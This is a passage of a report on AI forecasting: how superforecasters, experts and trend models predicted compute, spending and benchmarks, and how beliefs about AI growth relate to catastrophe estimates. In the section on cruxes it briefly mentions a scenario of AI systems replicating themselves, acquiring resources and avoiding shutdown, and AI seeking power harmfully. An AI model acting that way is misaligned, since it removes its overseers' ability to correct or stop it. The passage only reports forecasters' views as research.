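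The superforecasters' error on spending is much clearer. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $480 million on final training runs in 2024. If the largest of those runs took at least a third of that money, it cost more than twice the $70 million at the top of the superforecasters' 90% interval. Their median for 2030 was about $100 million. They also gave only about a 5% chance that the largest run of 2050 would cost more than $1 billion, but Grok 4 may have cost more than that in 2025.

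Cotra got the spending about right, so most of the error in her 2022 compute figure comes from her estimate of FLOP per dollar. Her original 2020 estimate, which assumed rented chips running at a third of their peak speed, matches the rate that Denain and Wu's numbers imply, but her 2022 revision made it less accurate.

Hadshar reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, using an Epoch AI estimate that the best chips delivered about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That was already above Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 and outside the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. The two measures differ tenfold, probably because Hadshar's spreads a chip's purchase price over its working life, while rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and chips in a real training run work far below their peak speed. The XPT question was about retail prices, so Hadshar's measure is the fairer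 test of the superforecasters, and it shows they were too pessimistic. The rental measure is better for judging what a training budget buys.

A simple trend predicted spending better than either group's judgement. Ben Cottier had estimated that the cost of final training runs tripled every year from 2009 to 2022. Starting from $50 million for GPT-4 in August 2022, that rate gives about $1.3 billion by mid-2025. The close match is partly luck, since both costs are uncertain, but the superforecasters' rate of 9% a year would have given only $64 million. Epoch AI's own model also projected too little growth. Even its highest rate, 91% a year, would take a $60 million run in 2023 to only about $220 million in 2025.

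Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked its users to forecast the same quantity since 2021, in *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). For one date, the median forecast was 16,980 petaFLOPS-days and the outcome was 13,500, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The forecast was about a quarter too high, which is a small error for this subject. The part of the question still open, due to resolve at the end of 2030, has a median forecast of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The record would need to grow only 1.6× a year from Grok 4 to reach that, so the median looks low even if compute growth slows a great deal.

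### Cotra's error on algorithms

Cotra also forecast growth rates, which Astral Codex Ten compares with later data, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model with Epoch AI's estimates for 2020 to 2025 and Epoch's projections from companies' plans. Cotra and Davidson came close on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

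In Crox's figures, physical compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0×, so effective compute grows 10.7×. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. That underestimate compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which neither model included.

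Cotra had warned that she had done very little research into algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any of the other three main parts of her model. According to Astral Codex Ten, her AlexNet comparison misled her, because later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on AlexNet's task, while much larger gains remained at the frontier.

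The later estimate of 3× a year is uncertain too. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply about 2.1×, and gains that don't depend on scale may be as low as 1.1×, which is below Cotra's forecast. But her model is about an extremely large training run, so savings that appear only at large scale should be counted. Even 2.1× a year is much faster than she expected.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on this input. They forecast a halving time of 1.6 years for ImageNet, while she forecast 2 to 3.5 years for a transformative model. Both forecasts were probably too slow, since the historical halving time on ImageNet was about nine months. A final score for the XPT question would require new measurements on ImageNet, which researchers had largely stopped using for this purpose.

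The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness early. He argued that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave the algorithmic forecast as a secondary example. He mainly criticized the assumption that hardware would keep improving, which has mattered less so far.

### The XPT accuracy study

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on all 38, which covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. Four of the AI outcomes surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group had given to those outcomes.

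| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised by each of the four results. However, the results are closer to one surprise than to four, because anyone who misjudged how quickly language models would improve after 2022 would have been wrong about all of them.

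Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why they had no clear advantage overall. In 2024, for example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

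Superforecasters and experts were more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but for training compute it would have been wrong by about a factor of five within a year.

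The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's forecast by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts did slightly better than predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. But a median can't correct an error that most of the group shares, and the XPT's spending forecast was itself a median.

The study also found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero. However, participants differed so little in accuracy that even a real connection would have been hard to find. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer the more accurate forecasters' risk estimates, but it can't show that accuracy is irrelevant.

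### LEAP's early record

LEAP began only in 2025, so few of its questions have outcomes yet. In the early results, progress has again been faster than the panel expected. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

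This miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages, because the section had only 15 problems at the time, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. The expert forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. On a test this small, a model that solves three more problems can raise the score by several years' worth of forecast progress.

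Measurements of time horizons are better evidence because they involve more tasks. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by 8 May METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That nearly matched the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months, they passed eight hours in early October, years before the panel's median dates of 2030 (experts) and 2028 (superforecasters), and will reach about 14 hours by the end of December. METR has since moved to harder tasks, so this projection is only approximate.

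The panel had also given a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a prize of $1 million. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI assistance in November 2026. Events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so this outcome alone doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. It is more informative alongside the benchmark results, because the panel's errors so far have been in the same direction.

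### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have a better record on benchmarks. AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents heard of the survey through AI Digest's own newsletter and posts. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. They are therefore unrepresentative of AI researchers, let alone the public. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

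| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
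| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting values, the second dates from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which came partway through the survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The final median was accurate largely because of people who answered later.

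Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which some expected to rise quickly to the benchmark's practical ceiling of about 90%. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. Binksmith and colleagues also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

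An outdated starting point also affected the revenue forecast. The $4.7 billion figure used data for OpenAI from August 2024, and a better figure for the end of the year was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome. This was the survey's largest proportional underestimate and the one most relevant to inputs, since revenue helps pay for compute.

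Cotra came third overall. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she says reverses the conventional wisdom. A forecaster who expected AI to pass tests quickly but earn little money would have underestimated how readily customers would pay.

The record on dangerous capabilities was mixed. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity risk from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and it did both. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. Many respondents had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with biological threats. Scoring this question took some judgement because OpenAI replaced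 its rating system during the year. In May, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to declare the question unresolvable.

### How much can a short record tell us?

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is partly because people who agree about next year's scores can disagree about what those scores mean. Someone may expect rapid gains on programming tests and still think that automating most work will take decades.

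Measurement error also limits how well a few years of data can test forecasts of compute growth. Estimates of the compute used in a single training run can be wrong by a factor of three. Growth rates of 4× and 5× a year take almost five years to produce a threefold difference, so we can't distinguish them by comparing two runs a year apart. Growth of 5× a year takes only about ten months to produce the same difference from the 1.3× a year implied by the XPT superforecasters' forecast. The existing record is therefore long enough to provide strong evidence against that forecast, but too short to show which trend modellers are more accurate when their rates are similar.

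Some outcomes are much more informative than others. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times as much as the experts did (99% against 91%), which is hardly any evidence in their favour.

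Little data exists on the accuracy of forecasts made more than ten years ahead. The pseudonymous researcher niplav, who studied how accuracy changes with the length of a forecast, knew of no large collection of such forecasts with known outcomes. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, a later analysis, found too many confounding factors in the available data to draw confident conclusions. One likely confounder is that people choose different questions for different periods. If the long-range questions are easier, forecasters can appear better at predicting the distant future than the near one.

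Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it is also difficult to find short-range outcomes that stand in for long-range ones. For example, an accurate forecast of training compute in 2027 would show that a forecaster understands chip supply and company budgets, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can predict how governments will respond to a dangerous AI system in 2045.

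Short-range records still have some value. Metaculus reviewed its resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Yes-or-no forecasts are often measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Critics had called Metaculus' score of 0.207 close to chance, which Metaculus disputes. The site's forecasters did better on questions that asked for a quantity, as most questions about inputs do.

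### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now roughly match skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. Another model reviews their reasoning before the system gives a final probability.

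The finding that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were "statistically indistinguishable" does not show that they were equally accurate. The institute could not reject equal accuracy (p = 0.41), but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems that answered different questions. This extrapolation becomes less reliable every year.

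A direct contest between humans and AI avoids that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

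Some of the AI systems' success may come from copying. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and on these the systems can see the current market price or crowd forecast. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute has not examined whether the top systems do more than aggregate these prices. It notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that clearly beat the price they were given. The superforecasters' median did not clearly beat it either, though it and Cassi's system came close. The objection therefore applies to the benchmark as a test of independent judgement more than to AI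 systems in particular.

All of this evidence concerns the near future. The 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament concerned events between January and May of that year. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench also skew towards the shortest time frames.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and asks how well that skill carries over to other kinds. His first example is conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because a forecast has no outcome if its condition is never met, and if the condition is met, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. A forecast of catastrophe by 2050 given rapid AI progress is hard to score for the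 same reason, and also requires a wait of more than two decades. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can produce such forecasts cheaply, but the outcomes needed to check them won't arrive any sooner.

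## Do people who expect faster AI growth also expect more catastrophe?

To some extent, people who expect faster AI growth also expect more catastrophe. In 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) thought an AI catastrophe this century was five times as likely after rapid AI progress as after slow progress. But worried and sceptical forecasters' estimates of the risk often differ by far more than a factor of five, and most of that disagreement remains when they assume the same rate of progress.

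The law of total probability separates beliefs about growth from beliefs about danger:

*P(catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe | fast) + P(not fast) × P(catastrophe | not fast)*

The vertical bar means "given". Two people can reach different totals because they disagree about how likely fast progress is or about what would follow from it. Four studies supply at least some of these numbers.

### The risk gap in the 2022 tournament

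Participants in the XPT estimated the probability of extinction and of catastrophe (the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years). The table shows their median estimates for the period up to 2100. The experts are AI specialists in the first two rows and specialists of all kinds in the last two.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
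| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |

Superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how deadly one would be. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast suggests that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, while experts gave it 25%. This difference accounts for only a factor of 1.4 in the eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts.

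In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, even though the experts gave transformative AI a 16% chance of arriving by 2070.

Karger and colleagues found that the individual tournament participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If these people were worried mainly because they expected faster growth, their short-range forecasts should have been unusually extreme too. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants would forecast. As a group, the experts expected faster progress on AI benchmarks than the superforecasters did, so there was some association between expectations of growth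 and of risk. However, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relation to beliefs about risk.

Shared social circles could explain part of that association. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who spends time with people worried about AI may come to expect both faster progress and greater danger, without either belief causing the other.

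Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. The organisers asked members of the public about extinction risk in two ways. The median answer was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of other unlikely events. Forecasters with more practice are probably less sensitive to wording, but a change of format could easily produce the difference between 0.38% and 0.225% for the same group.

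### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study had 22 participants, whose views on AI risk were far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the 11 concerned participants, all domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

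The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to something that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments, the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap between their forecasts.

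The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agree on whether powerful AI will arrive this century, so this explains little of the gap between their risk forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.12% and 20%. If we ignore the risk from weaker systems, the probability of existential catastrophe given such AI is about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20 ÷ 0.88). If the groups swapped their forecasts of powerful AI but kept these conditional probabilities, their overall forecasts of catastrophe would barely change.

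This calculation leaves out timing. Powerful AI that arrives in 2040 has 60 years to cause a catastrophe by 2100, while AI that arrives in 2095 has five. The groups could therefore agree on the 90% and still disagree about growth in a way that affects the risk of catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change their views on the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

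Simple arithmetic helps explain why the expected effect is so small. A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives METR a 50% chance of finding these capabilities, and would put the risk at 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't. Their current forecast must be 20%. If a sceptic also gives the finding a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't, the gap between the two forecasters will be either 29 points or 9.9. The average is 19.45 points, which is the gap they have now. A question can narrow their expected gap only if they disagree about its answer, so forecasters who largely agree about the near future can't expect its events to bring their risk forecasts much closer.

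In the actual study, the sceptics thought the finding had about a 1% chance of occurring, but said it would raise their risk forecast from 0.1% to about 1%. So the question would be a good test of their view, even though they didn't expect the answer to change their minds.

The cruxes are also evidence that growth is not the main source of disagreement. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, though one was a declared war between major powers lasting at least a year. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities ranked low, although forecasters have the most data on those subjects.

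The groups agreed more closely when they considered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. Because the question changed both the period and the harms, it is unclear from the answers which change brought the groups closer. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, which suggests that timing was important.

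Those dates are hard to interpret because the question did not distinguish a hostile takeover from a welcome transfer of power. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether the question covered people relying on AI advisers who served them faithfully. He also thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, so the gap between forecasts of extinction could differ a good deal from the gap between forecasts of extremely bad outcomes.

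The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study agreed that AI will surpass humans at most cognitive work this century, but their estimates of the chance that it will destroy civilisation differed more than a hundredfold. The researchers selected participants for their disagreement, so we can't use the study to estimate how common either view is.

### The acceleration pilot

The 2023 study dealt mostly with AI's eventual capabilities. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey about the speed of progress. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a millionfold in those two years.

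The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Neither group thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute was likely. They thought a surge could come most easily from post-training.

The two groups' medians moved closer when participants assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written to inform governments, describes this as a rise in "forecasters' estimates" to 18%, which obscures how little the experts' median changed. Assuming success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, had little effect because many participants already expected AI to do very well on it by 2027.

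Experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts of acceleration but different forecasts of its effects, which suggests that expectations of growth are not the main source of their disagreement about what AI will do to society. The survey covered four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The relative increases were similar, but the superforecasters had started so low that a large gap remained.

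We can also calculate how far the experts' growth forecast alone could have moved a superforecaster. Let *a* be the superforecaster's probability of an extreme event if progress accelerates threefold, and *b* the probability if it does not. With an 8% chance of acceleration and an overall probability of 0.5%,

*0.08 × a + 0.92 × b = 0.5%*

If the superforecaster adopts the experts' 20% but keeps *a* and *b*, the new total is 0.20 × *a* + 0.80 × *b*. That total is largest when all of the danger comes from acceleration, so that *b* is zero and *a* is 6.25%. The result is

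*0.20 × 6.25% = 1.25%*

Adopting the experts' growth forecast would therefore raise the superforecaster's probability of catastrophe by at most 0.75 percentage points, while the gap is at least 17.5 points. The effect looks larger as a ratio, since the probability could rise 2.5-fold and the whole gap is about 36-fold. Even if the superforecaster were certain that progress would accelerate, the probability could rise only to 6.25%.

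This limit holds for an individual with consistent forecasts, but group medians follow the law of total probability only roughly. Suppose three people give acceleration chances of 1%, 10% and 50%, and think the chances of it leading to an extreme event are 10%, 1% and 50%, in the same order. If the event can't happen without acceleration, their overall probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 25%, with a median of 0.1%. Multiplying the median chance of acceleration by the median conditional probability (10% × 10%) gives 1%, ten times the actual median. Participants in the pilot disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so errors of this kind could be large. The gap remained when forecasts were conditioned on acceleration, which is more direct evidence.

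The pilot was small, and its experts do not represent AI researchers in general. Its extreme events also aren't all harmful, so the 18% measures belief in upheaval more than belief in catastrophe. For example, world energy consumption could double because of an economic boom, which an optimist might expect and welcome.

Events may soon test the pilot's growth forecasts. The upper end of METR's estimate of recent acceleration at Anthropic, a threefold speed-up, is close to the survey's condition, though it uses a different baseline and covers only one company. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 rate in 2027 and four times that rate in 2028, the two years would bring six years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, enough to meet the condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone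 than on the world's best human researchers working without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. If they are right, the experts' 20% was too low. The pilot gives little reason to think that seeing such fast progress would settle the dispute about its consequences.

### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group, the LEAP panel, for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI if progress to 2030 is slow (AI remains an assistant) and if it is rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks). The table gives the experts' medians, with the overall forecast from the same survey in the middle column.

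| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is highest for 2030, perhaps because AI that is still only an assistant is unlikely to kill 800 million people in the next few years. By 2100, AI that progressed slowly in the 2020s will have had seven more decades to catch up.

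To see what a belief about growth implies, treat all progress other than rapid as slow. If rapid progress has a 10% chance, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

*0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8%*

If rapid progress has a 40% chance, it is

*0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%*

Quadrupling the estimated chance of rapid progress nearly doubles the estimated risk of catastrophe. Someone who shares the median expert's view of growth but thinks both rapid and slower progress are twice as dangerous would put the risk at 5.6% instead of 2.8%. To reach 5.6% by changing only the growth forecast, they would have to raise the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 45%.

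Anyone who accepts the two conditional forecasts must put the risk between 2% and 10%, however fast they expect progress to be. Differing beliefs about growth can therefore change the forecast by at most a factor of five. That is substantial, but smaller than the eightfold gap in the XPT's extinction forecasts and much smaller than the 167-fold gap between the two camps in 2023.

The risk forecasts don't reliably show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If rapid and slow progress were the only scenarios, an overall risk of 5% in the 2100 forecasts would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, since 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. The same calculation gives 25% for the 2050 forecasts and 24% for the 2030 forecasts. The answers differ because the forecasts are medians and because LEAP's scenarios also include moderate progress. Moderate progress probably carries an intermediate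 risk, in which case the calculation overstates the chance of rapid progress. LEAP's first survey doesn't give a probability either, because the 23% it reported for rapid progress was an expected share of votes.

The 2026 experts overall forecast a 5% risk by 2100, less than half the 12% forecast by the XPT's AI specialists, even though AI had since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The main reason is probably that LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. This is another sign that a group's makeup can affect its risk estimate more than several years of news about AI.

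Experts and superforecasters on the panel agreed much more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk in earlier studies therefore don't mean they expect AI to be safe.

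Panelists also forecast harms that can be checked within a few years. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 after rapid progress and $46 billion after slow progress, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The two scenarios differ by a factor of about 1.5, much less than the fivefold difference for catastrophe. A correct cybercrime forecast would support the view that faster progress brings more harm, but it would provide little evidence about how often that harm becomes a global disaster.

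The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes similar forecasts by AI systems. In September 2026, the median estimate from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with individual estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the estimated risk by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. A modest surprise over six months is a much weaker condition than LEAP's rapid scenario, so a smaller effect makes sense. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in an earlier test by the institute, so their conditional forecasts deserve extra caution.

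### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which a condition holds, and those worlds may differ from others in many ways. The LEAP results therefore do not imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold. Alexander gives the example of forecasting the economy if the Democrats win the next election. A bad economy might cause them to win and then continue, so a forecast of a bad economy if they win would not show that electing them harms it.

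AI progress could have the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments enter an arms race over AI. A race makes rapid progress more likely and makes governments careless about safety. For simplicity, assume that the speed of progress itself doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe.

| World | Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 60% | 10% |
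| No arms race | 20% | 2% |

Rapid progress occurs with a race in 30% of all cases and without one in 10%, so three quarters of the cases with rapid progress include a race. Since the probability of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 2% without one, the probability given rapid progress is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2%, or 8%. Only a third of the cases without rapid progress include a race, so the probability there is about 4.7%. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore report a much higher risk given rapid progress, even though slowing progress alone would not reduce the risk.

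The bias can also go the other way. A war over Taiwan could slow AI progress by cutting off the supply of chips, and could also make governments more willing to use dangerous AI weapons. Slow progress would then look more dangerous than it would be in peacetime, and the comparison would understate the benefit of slowing down.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by asking about more conditions at once. In the example, people asked separately about worlds with and without a race would give the same risk for rapid and slow progress within each, which would show that speed has no effect. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander notes that forecasting them all would be an absurd burden for humans, but would only cost more with AI systems. Nobody has established how well this approach works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing methods in *Freeciv*, a computer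 strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

The institute claims only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress, which is a fair description. The experts' explanations offer some support for the idea that speed itself adds risk. Both the optimists and the pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but their explanations don't show how much of the fivefold difference comes from this effect.

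Policymakers mostly need to know whether faster AI progress would itself raise the risk of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Questions about specific policies would be more useful than LEAP's question about progress in general, but the answers can be biased in the same way if governments tend to adopt strict rules only when the danger is already high.

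### Compute is one step further away

LEAP's scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not how much compute developers used to build it. A forecast of training compute therefore needs an additional estimate before anyone can combine it with the experts' figures:

*P(catastrophe | compute growth) = P(rapid | compute growth) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow | compute growth) × P(catastrophe | slow)*

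If continued fast growth in compute raised the chance of rapid AI progress from 10% to 25%, LEAP's medians would imply a rise in the risk by 2100 from 2.8% to 4%. Even for someone certain that compute will grow fast, the 10% risk forecast for the rapid-progress scenario would be too high, because compute growth doesn't guarantee the capabilities in that scenario.

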